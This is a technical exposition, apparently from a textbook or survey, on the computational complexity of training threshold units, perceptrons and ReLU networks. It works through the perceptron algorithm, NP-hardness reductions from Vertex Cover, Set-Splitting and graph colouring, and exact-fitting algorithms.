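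### Linear programming as a finder

Linear programming is the problem of maximizing a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. To use it as a finder, Anthony and Bartlett introduce one more unknown, $\gamma$, and maximize it subject to

$$w\cdot x_i - \theta \geq \gamma \ \text{ if } y_i = 1, \qquad w\cdot x_i - \theta \leq -\gamma \ \text{ if } y_i = 0.$$

A further constraint limits the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold to at most 1, since otherwise doubling them all would double $\gamma$. If the maximum $\gamma$ is positive, the solution labels the whole sample correctly. If it is zero, no perceptron fits the sample, because lowering a consistent perceptron's threshold very slightly would make $\gamma$ positive.

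Algorithms such as Karmarkar's interior-point method solve linear programs in polynomial time. The perceptron has VC dimension $n+1$, so this finder is an efficient learning algorithm in the realizable setting. Its running time also depends on the number of digits in the solution, but it stays polynomial for binary inputs because integer weights with $O(n\log n)$ digits can represent every perceptron.

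The finder relies on being free to choose any weights. Pitt and Valiant showed in 1988 that if every weight must be 0 or 1, proper learning is hard even in the realizable setting, unless RP = NP. This smaller class needs fewer examples (see the earlier table) but is harder to fit. A learner that may return real weights avoids the problem by using linear programming on the larger sample that real weights require.

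### The perceptron algorithm

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron algorithm, from the 1950s, is simpler. It starts with all weights and the threshold at zero and goes through the sample repeatedly, changing the weights and threshold only when the neuron makes a mistake. If the neuron outputs 0 for an example $x$ labelled 1, the algorithm adds $x$ to $w$ and subtracts 1 from $\theta$. If the neuron outputs 1 for an example $x$ labelled 0, the algorithm subtracts $x$ from $w$ and adds 1 to $\theta$. It stops after a full pass without mistakes.

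Suppose the sample consists of the points (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), and (1,1), in that order, and OR gives them the labels 0, 1, 1, and 1. The algorithm makes five updates.

| Pass | Mislabelled example | Output | New weights | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | 1 | (0,0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1,0) | 0 | (1,0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0,0) | 1 | (1,0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0,1) | 0 | (1,1) | 0 |
| 3 | (0,0) | 1 | (1,1) | 1 |

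The fourth pass finds no mistakes, so the algorithm returns weights (1,1) and threshold 1.

The perceptron convergence theorem limits the number of updates. Take a consistent perceptron $(w^*, \theta^*)$, scaled so that the squares of its weights and threshold add up to 1. Its margin $\gamma$ is the smallest value of $|w^*\cdot x_i - \theta^*|$ in the sample. Let $R$ be the length of the longest input. Each update increases $w^*\cdot w + \theta^*\theta$ by at least $\gamma$. It also increases the squared length $\|w\|^2 + \theta^2$ by at most $R^2+1$, because the algorithm corrects in the direction opposite to its mistake. After $u$ updates, the length of $(w,\theta)$ is therefore at least $u\gamma$ and at most $\sqrt{u(R^2+1)}$, so

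$$u \leq \frac{R^2+1}{\gamma^2}.$$

For the OR sample, the largest possible margin is $1/3$, with both weights equal to $2/3$ and threshold $1/3$. Since $R^2 = 2$, the theorem's upper bound is 27 updates.

The margin can be exponentially small, and the algorithm can then need exponentially many updates. Anthony and Bartlett use a function that alternates ANDs and ORs. With four inputs it is "$x_4$ and ($x_3$ or ($x_2$ and $x_1$))", and the pattern continues with more inputs. For any even number of inputs $n$, they construct $n+1$ examples that only this perceptron function fits. In every perceptron that computes the function, the last weight is at least $3^{(n-2)/4}$ times the smaller of the first two. An update changes each weight by at most 1, so the algorithm needs at least $3^{(n-2)/4}$ updates. With 100 inputs and 101 examples, that is about 490 billion updates.

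The perceptron algorithm is therefore a consistent-hypothesis finder but not an efficient one. It reaches a large weight in steps of 1, whereas the running time of linear programming depends on the number of digits in the weight. The slow case requires a specially constructed sample. Eric Baum showed in 1990 that the algorithm is efficient in the realizable setting when the inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere.

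### Why minimizing mistakes is hard

If no perceptron fits the whole sample, a sample-error minimizer must choose which inequalities to violate. We could leave out every group of $k$ examples in turn and run linear programming on the rest. This takes polynomial time for a fixed $k$, but 500 examples contain about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ groups of seven, and in general $k$ grows with the sample size.

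Anthony and Bartlett use the name BP-FIT for the H-FIT problem for perceptrons with binary inputs, which is to decide whether some perceptron labels the sample with at most $k$ mistakes. They prove that BP-FIT is NP-hard by reducing Vertex Cover to it. A graph consists of vertices, some of which are joined in pairs by edges, and a vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. Vertex Cover is the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most $k$ vertices.

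The reduction turns a graph with $v$ vertices into a sample in which each example has $2v$ binary inputs, two for each vertex. Each vertex becomes one example labelled 1, and each edge becomes two examples labelled 0. For a graph with vertices 1, 2 and 3 and edges 1–2 and 2–3, the sample has seven examples.

| Part of the graph | Inputs equal to 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | 1 and 4 | 1 |
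| Vertex 2 | 2 and 5 | 1 |
| Vertex 3 | 3 and 6 | 1 |
| Edge 1–2 | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Edge 1–2 | 4 and 5 | 0 |
| Edge 2–3 | 2 and 3 | 0 |
| Edge 2–3 | 5 and 6 | 0 |

A small cover gives a perceptron with few mistakes. Both inputs of a vertex get weight −1 if the vertex is in the cover and 1 if it is not, and the threshold is 1. At least one end of each edge is in the cover, so the weighted sum for an edge example is 0 or −2, and the output is correctly 0. For a vertex example, the sum is 2 if the vertex is outside the cover, so the output is correctly 1, and −2 if the vertex is in the cover, so the output is wrongly 0. The number of mistakes therefore equals the size of the cover. In the example, vertex 2 alone is a cover, and the perceptron mislabels only the example for vertex 2.

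Conversely, few mistakes give a small cover. Suppose a perceptron labels the examples for vertices 1 and 2 correctly. Then $w_1 + w_4 \geq \theta$ and $w_2 + w_5 \geq \theta$. Adding these and regrouping gives

$$(w_1 + w_2) + (w_4 + w_5) \geq 2\theta,$$

so at least one of the two brackets is at least $\theta$. The perceptron then outputs 1 for at least one of the examples for edge 1–2, which is a mistake. Every edge therefore has a mistake either at one of its ends or in one of its own two examples. To build a cover, take every vertex whose example the perceptron mislabels, and one end of an edge for each mislabelled edge example. This gives at most as many vertices as there are mistakes.

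The smallest possible number of mistakes is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover, so a fast algorithm for BP-FIT would solve Vertex Cover. The theorem linking H-FIT to learning then implies that no efficient proper algorithm learns perceptrons in the agnostic setting unless RP = NP.

### Even beating chance is hard

A learner might accept a perceptron that makes more mistakes than necessary. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket, 2017) reports that earlier work had shown it is NP-hard to guarantee more than about 84/85 of the best possible number of correct labels. That result did not rule out useful approximations.

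Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues ruled these out in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* (2006), and Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra did so independently. For every constant $\varepsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to find a perceptron that labels a fraction $1/2 + \varepsilon$ of the sample correctly, even when some perceptron labels a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ correctly. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this means that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a perceptron that gets 51% right, even when one exists that gets 99% right. Getting half right is trivial, because a perceptron with zero weights can give every input the more common label. Guruswami and Raghavendra's proof also covers binary inputs.

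A proof sketch in *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2010) explains the figure of one half. The examples come in pairs. Moving a point $r$ a tiny distance in a fixed direction gives an input with label 1, and moving it the same distance the opposite way gives an input with label 0. Let $f(r)$ be the perceptron's weighted sum at $r$ minus its threshold. After rescaling, the values at the two inputs are $f(r) + \tau$ and $f(r) - \tau$ for a very small $\tau$. Unless $f(r)$ is within $\tau$ of zero, both values have the same sign, and the perceptron gets exactly one of the two labels right. It can beat one half only by making $f(r)$ almost zero for a substantial share of the points. Diakonikolas and colleagues choose the points so that any weights that do this give a good solution to a puzzle called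 Unique Games.

Correct labels for a large majority of the sample therefore don't make the search easy. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves the same result when the rule that fits a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the examples is an AND of some of the inputs, so the simplicity of the best rule doesn't help either.

### Polynomial thresholds and the Unique Games theorem

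A polynomial threshold unit of degree $d$ applies its threshold to a degree-$d$ polynomial in its inputs. For example, a unit of degree 2 might output 1 when $x_1x_2 - 3x_3 \geq 2$. Linear programming still finds a consistent hypothesis for any fixed degree, because we can treat each product of inputs as an extra input. With 100 original inputs and degree 2, there are 5,150 inputs in total.

For the agnostic setting, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, if the Unique Games Conjecture holds, then for any fixed $d$ no polynomial-time algorithm can find a degree-$d$ unit that classifies a fraction $1/2+\varepsilon$ of the examples correctly, even when another classifies $1-\varepsilon$ correctly. Without the conjecture, they could prove hardness only for degree 2. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. A Unique Games puzzle asks for an assignment of one of $k$ values to each variable.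 Each constraint links two variables and, for every value of one, allows exactly one value of the other. The conjecture states that, for large enough $k$, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some assignment satisfies almost all constraints from those in which every assignment satisfies only a tiny fraction.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean certificate (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) states the theorem as a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to Unique Games. Combining this reduction with that of Diakonikolas and colleagues turns a 3-SAT formula into a labelled sample, so their result now assumes only that P ≠ NP.

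This removes an assumption from their proof, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues had already proved the conclusion without it in 2017. They showed that for every fixed $d$ it is NP-hard to distinguish samples that some perceptron fits with accuracy $1-\delta$ from those on which no degree-$d$ polynomial threshold unit has accuracy above $1/2+\delta$. A perceptron is a polynomial threshold unit of degree 1, so this covers the earlier result. Their reduction starts from Label Cover, a related puzzle already proved NP-hard.

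The same OpenAI release includes a proof that approximating the smallest vertex cover within any fixed factor below two is NP-hard. By the reduction above, approximating the fewest mistakes a perceptron can make within any such factor is also NP-hard. This adds nothing new here either, because the 2006 theorem with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ already rules out any factor below 49.

### Cases where agnostic learning is feasible

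The perceptrons in the Vertex Cover reduction use all their inputs. If at most a fixed number $k$ of weights may be non-zero, an efficient sample-error minimizer exists. It lists the labellings with the procedure mentioned earlier, which Anthony and Bartlett call Splitting, and picks the one with the fewest mistakes.

For each choice of $k$ inputs, the procedure goes through every group of at most $k+1$ examples and every assignment of $1$ or $-1$ to those examples. For each assignment, it solves the linear equations that make $w\cdot x - \theta$ equal to the assigned values. Each solution gives a labelling of the whole sample, which the procedure adds to its list if it is new.

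This procedure finds every labelling that a perceptron with these $k$ inputs can produce. For any such labelling, we can shift and scale $w\cdot x - \theta$ so that it is at least 1 on every example labelled 1 and at most −1 on every example labelled 0. The weights and thresholds that satisfy these inequalities form a region with flat sides in $k+1$ dimensions. Some group of at most $k+1$ sides has a common intersection that lies entirely within the region. Replacing the inequalities for those sides with equations and solving them therefore gives a perceptron with the required labelling, and the procedure tries every such system of equations.

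The running time is $O(n^{2k}2^k m^{2k+3})$. With ten inputs, 100 examples and $k=2$, the method solves about 59 million small systems. The exponents of $n$ and $m$ increase with $k$, so the method is efficient only when $k$ is fixed.

Assumptions about the noise can also make learning feasible. Avrim Blum, Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala gave an efficient algorithm for learning perceptrons when noise flips each label independently with the same probability, as in the earlier example with a rate of 0.1. Edith Cohen later showed that the output can itself be a perceptron. In the hardness proofs, the examples with wrong labels are chosen deliberately rather than at random.

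Restricting the distribution of the inputs helps too. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* assumes that all $2^n$ binary inputs are equally likely. Its algorithm reaches an error of $\eta^c + \varepsilon$, for some constant $c > 0$, even if an adversary corrupts a fraction $\eta$ of the examples in any way. This is weaker than $\mathrm{opt}_P(H) + \varepsilon$, but for small $\eta$ it is far better than chance. The NP-hardness results rule out such a guarantee for arbitrary distributions.

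### One ReLU

A single ReLU outputs $\max(0, w\cdot x + b)$, where $b$ is an adjustable constant. Its output is a real number, so the usual training problem is to minimize the squared differences between outputs and labels.

*The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (Manurangsi and Reichman, 2018) shows that finding a ReLU with zero training error is again a linear programming problem. A positive label $y$ requires $w\cdot x + b = y$, and a label of 0 requires $w\cdot x + b \leq 0$. No ReLU can fit a negative label. For example, if the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 have labels 0, 0, 1 and 3, the two positive labels require $2w + b = 1$ and $3w + b = 3$, so $w = 2$ and $b = -3$. At inputs 0 and 1, $w\cdot x + b$ is then −3 and −1, so the ReLU outputs 0 at both and fits all four examples.

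Minimizing the squared error is NP-hard when no perfect fit exists. Dey, Wang and Xie (2018), in *An Approximation Algorithm for training One-Node ReLU Neural Network*, prove this by a reduction from Subset Sum, and Manurangsi and Reichman by one from Set Cover, which asks whether $k$ sets from a given collection contain all the elements between them. The Set Cover reduction uses one weight $w_S$ for each set $S$ and two further weights $a$ and $c$. Writing $[z]_+$ for $\max(0,z)$ and $\tau$ for a very small positive number, the examples ask for:

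- $[a]_+ = 1$, and $[c]_+ = \tau$ in $k+1$ copies;
- $[a + \text{the sum of } w_S \text{ over all sets } S \text{ containing } i]_+ = 0$ for each element $i$;
- $[c + w_S]_+ = \tau$ for each set $S$.

Let $a = 1$ and $c = \tau$. We give each chosen set the weight −1 and every other set the weight 0. An element's example then has zero error if at least one chosen set contains it. For each chosen set, the output is 0 instead of $\tau$, which adds $\tau^2$ to the total squared error. A cover of $k$ sets therefore has a total of $k\tau^2$, and Manurangsi and Reichman show that any weights with an error this small yield a cover of at most $k$ sets. The reduction depends on the flat part of the ReLU. A linear unit would output $\tau - 1$ for a chosen set, with a squared error of 1, and ordinary least squares can find the best linear unit quickly.

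Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) prove in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* that it is NP-hard even to approximate the least squared error within a factor that grows almost as fast as a power of $nm$. But Dey and colleagues give an algorithm that solves about $m^k$ convex problems, for any fixed $k$, and returns a ReLU whose squared error is at most $m/k$ times the minimum. The algorithm searches over which positively labeled examples the ReLU should output 0 on, starting with the smallest labels. If the minimum is zero, it finds a perfect fit, so it is also a consistent-hypothesis finder.

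The difficulty of training depends on the loss. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier, 2021) extends NP-hardness to the sum of the errors raised to any fixed positive power, but gives a polynomial-time algorithm for minimizing the largest single error. If every error must be at most $t$, each example again gives linear inequalities. A label above $t$ requires $w\cdot x+b$ to be within $t$ of it, and a label $y$ between $-t$ and $t$ requires only $w\cdot x+b \leq y+t$. Squared error is hard to minimize because the algorithm must choose which examples to fit worse so that others fit better, and that choice does not arise when every example must meet the same bound.

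Goel and colleagues also give an algorithm with a small additive error. If the inputs and the weight vector have length at most 1, and the labels lie between −1 and 1, it gets within $\varepsilon$ of the least average squared error in time $2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ times a polynomial in $n$ and $m$. This running time is polynomial for any fixed $\varepsilon$, but efficient learning also requires it to be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

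Two lower bounds on running time have lost their support. Froese and colleagues argued that the exponent in the brute-force time of $m^{O(n)}$ is essentially the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Moon (2026) reported a refutation of that hypothesis in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Goel and colleagues argued that the $1/\varepsilon^2$ in their exponent is necessary, assuming that finding dense parts of a graph takes exponential time even when every vertex has few neighbours. We can write that graph problem as a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to the number of vertices, so the 3-SAT algorithm that refutes the hypothesis also refutes this assumption. Faster algorithms may exist in both cases, but they could not run in polynomial time on all samples unless P = NP, because the NP-hardness proofs use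 neither assumption.

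## The difficulty of fitting networks with hidden units

A single threshold unit has an efficient finder because each labelled example gives one linear inequality in the weights. In a network with hidden units, a label fixes only the final output, so a finder has to choose the output of each hidden unit on each example as well as the weights. With two hidden threshold units and 500 examples, there are $4^{500}$ ways to assign the hidden outputs. Most are impossible because a threshold unit can produce only some labellings, but the number of possible ones still grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

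### Two hidden threshold units

In 1987 J. Stephen Judd showed that deciding whether a given network has weights that fit a given sample is NP-complete, even if the weights have to fit only two thirds of the examples. Judd's networks had irregular wiring and a number of hidden units that grew with the number of inputs, so his result left open whether small, regular networks were easy to train.

Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, proved that fitting a sample is hard even for one of the simplest networks with a hidden layer. The network has $n$ binary inputs, two hidden threshold units and a threshold output unit. Each hidden unit divides the input space with a plane, so together they cut it into at most four regions. The output unit receives only two bits, which identify the region. Since a threshold unit can't compute "exactly one of the two bits is 1",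 the network can fit a sample in only two ways. Either a single plane separates the two labels, or one of the four regions contains all the examples with one label and none with the other.

Linear programming can check whether a single plane separates the points, so the hard part is finding two. Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1986 that a similar problem is NP-complete for real-valued points, but his proof doesn't work for binary inputs. Blum and Rivest reduce from Set-Splitting, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a set can be divided into two parts so that no subset in a given list lies entirely within one part.

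Each example in the sample has one input for each element of the set. The example with all inputs 0 has label 1. For each element, the example in which only that element's input is 1 has label 0. For each subset, the example in which the inputs for its elements are 1 and the rest are 0 has label 1. If the set is {1, 2, 3} and the subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the examples 000, 110 and 011 have label 1, and 100, 010 and 001 have label 0.

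Suppose first that the output unit computes AND. The parts {2} and {1, 3} split both subsets and give the two hidden units. The first unit has weights (3, −1, 3) and the second has weights (−1, 3, −1), both with threshold −1/2. Of the six examples, the first unit outputs 0 only on 010 and the second only on 100 and 001, so the network fits all six.

Conversely, a network that fits the sample gives a splitting. For each single-element example, at least one hidden unit outputs 0, and we put the element in that unit's part. Suppose some subset lay entirely in the part of a unit with weights $w$ and threshold $\theta$. Then $w_i < \theta$ for each of its elements. Also, $\theta \leq 0$ because the unit must output 1 when all inputs are 0. The sum of the subset's weights is therefore below $\theta$ too, so the unit outputs 0 on the subset's example, which has label 1. This contradicts the network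 fitting the sample.

Blum and Rivest extend their proof to every threshold output unit by adding three inputs and six examples. In these examples, all the original inputs are 0. The patterns 101 and 011 on the new inputs have label 1, and 100, 010, 001 and 111 have label 0. No single plane separates these labels, and no two planes confine all the examples with label 0 to one region. The output unit must therefore pick out the region that contains the examples with label 1, as AND does. The problem stays NP-complete even if every weight must be 1 or −1 and the two hidden units may differ only in their thresholds.

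### More hidden units and graph colouring

If every subset has two elements, we can draw the elements as the vertices of a graph and the subsets as its edges. Set-Splitting then becomes the problem of deciding whether the vertices can be coloured with two colours so that no edge joins vertices of the same colour. This is easy, because colouring one vertex forces the colours of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, until a conflict appears or every vertex connected to the first has a colour. A hardness proof for two hidden units therefore needs larger subsets. But colouring a graph with $k$ colours is NP-hard for every fixed $k \geq 3$, so with three or more hidden units the proof can use two-element subsets alone.

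Anthony and Bartlett give this version for networks with $k$ hidden threshold units and an AND output unit. They trace the method to Pitt and Valiant's proof that ORs of $k$ ANDs are hard to learn properly. For example, the graph with vertices 1 to 4 and edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4 can be coloured with $k = 3$ colours by giving vertices 1 and 4 colour A, vertex 2 colour B and vertex 3 colour C. Each colour becomes a hidden unit with threshold −1/2, weight −1 for vertices of its own colour and weight 1 for the others.

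| Example | Sum in unit A | Sum in unit B | Sum in unit C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vertex 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vertex 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vertex 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Vertex 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edge 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Edge 1–3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Edge 2–3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Edge 3–4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The network outputs 1 exactly when all three sums are at least −1/2, so it fits all nine examples. Conversely, if a network fits the examples, we can colour each vertex with the number of a hidden unit that outputs 0 on its example. If both ends of an edge $i$–$j$ had the same colour, that unit would have $w_i + w_j < 2\theta \leq \theta$ and would wrongly output 0 on the edge's example. Vertices 1, 2 and 3 are joined to one another and need three colours, so no network with two hidden units fits this sample.

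The smallest number of hidden units that fits such a sample therefore equals the smallest number of colours needed for the graph. An algorithm that always fitted the data with at most twice the minimum number of hidden units would also colour every graph with at most twice the minimum number of colours. Blum and Rivest thought such approximations were probably hard, so allowing a few extra hidden units may not make the search easy.

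For real-valued inputs, Anthony and Bartlett extend the hardness result to networks whose output unit can be any threshold unit. This covers the family in the running example, with $n$ inputs and five hidden units. The family's sample complexity grows only in proportion to $n$, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find consistent weights for every sample.

### Two hidden ReLUs

Combinatorial proofs suit threshold units because these units output only 0 or 1. *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions* (DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag, 1995) gave the first hardness result for a three-node network with a continuous, piecewise linear activation. Blum and Rivest had left the problem open for sigmoid networks. According to Anthony and Bartlett, Lee Jones proved in 1997 that even approximately minimizing the sample error is NP-hard for certain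 sigmoid networks with a linear output unit.

A network with two hidden ReLUs and a ReLU output can also represent a region bounded by two planes. Boob, Dey and Lan (2018), in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network*, use Megiddo's problem, in which all examples with label 1 must lie on the positive side of both planes and every other example must lie on the negative side of at least one. Let $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$ be linear functions that are negative on the positive sides of the two planes and positive on the other sides. The network

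$$\big[1 - [a_1(x)]_+ - [a_2(x)]_+\big]_+$$

outputs 1 wherever both functions are negative. If we multiply $a_1$ and $a_2$ by a large enough constant, at least one of them is 1 or more on every example with label 0, so the network outputs 0 there. Boob and colleagues add two inputs and 12 examples to ensure that any network that fits the sample gives a solution to Megiddo's problem.

Much of the later work uses a linear output unit instead, so that a network with $k$ hidden ReLUs computes

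$$\phi(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,[w_j \cdot x + b_j]_+ .$$

Goel, Klivans and colleagues showed that deciding whether a network with $k$ hidden ReLUs can fit a sample exactly is NP-hard for every fixed $k \geq 2$. For $k = 1$, it is a linear programming problem.

### An exact algorithm

In 2018 Raman Arora, Amitabh Basu, Poorya Mianjy and Anirbit Mukherjee gave an algorithm that finds the best weights for a network of this form. We can assume each outgoing weight $a_j$ is 1 or −1, because we can multiply $w_j$ and $b_j$ by $|a_j|$ instead. The algorithm tries all $2^k$ choices of signs and, for each hidden unit, every way a plane can divide the examples into those where the unit is active (its weighted sum is positive) and those where it outputs 0.

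After these choices, the network's output on each example is a linear function of the remaining unknowns. Requiring each unit to be active on the chosen examples adds a set of linear inequalities. Finding an exact fit is then a linear program, and minimizing the squared error is a convex problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. The algorithm solves the problem for each set of choices and returns the best result.

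With $m$ examples and $n$ inputs, a plane can divide the sample in about $m^n$ ways, so the running time for $k$ hidden units is about $2^k m^{nk}$ times a polynomial in the number of bits in the data. For 100 examples with two inputs, there are up to 9,902 divisions. Fitting one ReLU therefore means solving about 20,000 problems, and fitting five means solving about $3 \times 10^{21}$. The time is polynomial in $m$ when $n$ and $k$ are fixed, but the exponent grows with each hidden unit added.

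### Two inputs are enough

Arora and colleagues asked whether training time could be polynomial in the number of hidden units when the number of inputs is fixed. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2024) shows that it can't, unless P = NP. Even with only two inputs, deciding whether an exact fit exists is NP-hard if the number of hidden units can grow.

Their proof uses functions they call levees. Write $t = x_2 - s x_1$ for some slope $s$. Four ReLUs produce the function

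$$[t+2]_+ - [t+1]_+ - [t-1]_+ + [t-2]_+,$$

which is 0 up to $t = -2$, rises to 1 at $t = -1$, stays there until $t = 1$ and falls back to 0 at $t = 2$. Over the plane of inputs, this makes a flat-topped ridge along the line $x_2 = s x_1$, and the slope $s$ sets its direction.

The sample has to force the network to form levees whose directions come from a short list. Froese and Hertrich place examples on three closely spaced vertical lines, with labels on each line running 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 from bottom to top. A function with at most four bends can match these labels only by rising once and falling once. Four more examples on the middle line fix the function's exact heights there. The bends must also line up across the three lines, so only the directions of the levee's two sides remain free.

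A few more examples with label 0 remove this freedom. To restrict the slope $s$ to −1 or 1, we place them at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). At (2, 0) we have $t = -2s$, so the levee is 0 there if $s$ is 1 or −1 but positive for any slope in between. These examples also force the two sides to be parallel. Only two directions therefore fit the data, even though the network's weights can vary continuously.

The reduction starts from an NP-complete problem whose input is a list of groups of three variables. The task is to decide whether we can set each variable to true or false so that exactly one variable in each group is true. Each variable gets a levee whose slope is −1 if the variable is true and 1 if it is false. Each group gets a levee with three possible slopes, one for each variable that could be the true one. The levees are far enough apart that none interferes with the examples that control another.

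For each variable in each group, one more example links the group's selection to the variable's truth value. This example has label 1 and lies where the group's levee would cross the variable's levee if the group selected this variable and the variable were false. All other possible levees are 0 at this point. The network adds its levees together, so having both would give 2 and having neither would give 0. Fitting the label therefore requires exactly one of them, so the group selects this variable if and only if the variable is true. Since each group's levee has only one direction, the group selects exactly one variable.

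A problem with five variables and three groups becomes a sample of 279 examples for a network with 32 hidden ReLUs. The same idea works for hidden threshold units with a linear output unit. Two threshold units make a stripe of height 1, so 16 hidden units are enough.

Because the proof concerns exact fits, it also rules out approximating the smallest possible error within any factor. For example, an algorithm that guaranteed at most 1,000 times the smallest possible error would have to return zero error whenever an exact fit existed.

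Exact fitting is easier if every $a_j$ must be 1, which makes the network's function convex. Froese and Hertrich give an algorithm for this case whose running time is $2^{O(k^2n)}$ times a polynomial in $k$ and the size of the data. It assigns examples one at a time to the flat pieces of the function, of which there are at most $2^k$. Convexity lets the algorithm detect when earlier assignments already determine where another example belongs. Each assignment that isn't already determined removes at least one dimension from the space of possible weights, which has $k(n+1)$ dimensions. With two inputs and two hidden units, the search therefore has at most $4^7 = 16{,}384$ branches at its deepest level, however many examples there are. If the $a_j$ can have both signs, it is unknown whether networks with two inputs can be fitted exactly in a running time where the exponent of $m$ doesn't depend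 on $k$.

### Exact real weights

The algorithm of Arora and colleagues requires a single output because it removes all products of unknowns by moving $a_j$ into the other weights. With two outputs, each hidden unit has two outgoing weights, and we can remove only one of them this way. The other still multiplies $w_j$ and $b_j$, so the conditions for an exact fit are polynomial equations rather than linear ones.

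The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients. The class of problems that reduce to it, written ∃ℝ, contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Most researchers believe ∃ℝ is larger than NP. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, prove that fitting a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs is as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ, even with two inputs, two outputs and only 13 different labels.

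The reduction represents a real variable as the slope of one section of a ridge. An example placed where several ridges cross fixes the sum of their heights, which enforces equations such as $X + Y = Z$. Another kind of ridge appears in both outputs, with four bends in each. Three bends are in the same places in both outputs and the fourth is in a different place, which links the ridge's two slopes by the equation $XY = 1$. These two types of equation are enough to express any problem in ∃ℝ.

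The equations $Y + Y = X$ and $XY = 1$, with both variables positive, have the single solution $X = \sqrt2$, $Y = 1/\sqrt2$. A sample containing only rational numbers can encode these equations, yet no rational weights fit it exactly. Bertschinger and colleagues show that samples of this kind can require any algebraic number, meaning any root of a nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. An NP proof that an exact fit exists therefore can't always consist of the weights written out digit by digit. With one output, a short proof can instead list the sign of each unit's output weight and the examples on which the unit is active. A linear program can check this list, so the one-output problem is in NP.

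Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives the same explanation from the perspective of checking a trained network. When the weights are fixed and the input is unknown, every product has a constant factor, so the conditions for a ReLU network stay linear, whereas unknown weights multiply activations that are also unknown.

These results concern exact fits with weights of unlimited precision. Weights of only a few digits might achieve a small error, and Bertschinger and colleagues leave open whether an approximate version of the problem is in NP. They also know of no direct consequence of ∃ℝ-hardness for learnability.

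### Weights with a limited number of digits

Doron-Arad and Mossel study the training problem with rational weights whose total length in bits is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the problem. For piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, training is then NP-complete at any depth and with any number of outputs. It is in NP because a computer can check proposed weights by running the network exactly on every example in polynomial time.

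Deep networks with polynomial activations of degree two or more can produce extremely long numbers even when their weights are short. Squaring a number roughly doubles its number of digits, so forty layers that each square their input turn 3 into a number with about 1.7 trillion binary digits. Multiplying by an 8-bit weight adds about eight binary digits, so forty ReLU layers with one unit each add only about 320.

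Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that training with polynomial activations is #P-hard. The class #P consists of counting problems, such as finding how many assignments satisfy a formula. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger classes built on NP. If this training problem were in NP, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. The result holds even if a constant bounds the value at every unit, so large numbers are not the whole difficulty. The exact digits can still encode the result of a long calculation that nobody knows how to shorten.

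The proof uses an artificial loss function that depends on a single chosen digit of the output. With the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, Doron-Arad and Mossel obtain a somewhat weaker result. The difference between activations also depends on exact arithmetic. If the network rounds every activation's output to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does, training is NP-complete for other activations too. The result is therefore weak evidence about why practitioners prefer ReLUs.

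### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-hardness leaves open how slow an algorithm must be. Running times of $2^n m^3$ and $m^n$ are both polynomial in $m$ for fixed $n$, but with ten inputs and 1,000 examples the first is about $10^{12}$ and the second is $10^{30}$. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in $n$ if some algorithm solves it in time $f(n)$ times a polynomial whose degree doesn't depend on $n$, as in the first running time.

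Froese and Hertrich prove two hardness results for fitting data exactly with four ReLUs, or with two threshold units and a linear output. First, the problem is W[1]-hard, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for training would give one for Clique. Clique is the problem of deciding whether a graph contains $q$ vertices that are all joined to one another, parameterized by $q$. Second, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm solves the training problem in time $f(n)\,m^{o(n)}$, so the exponent of $m$ must grow in proportion to $n$.

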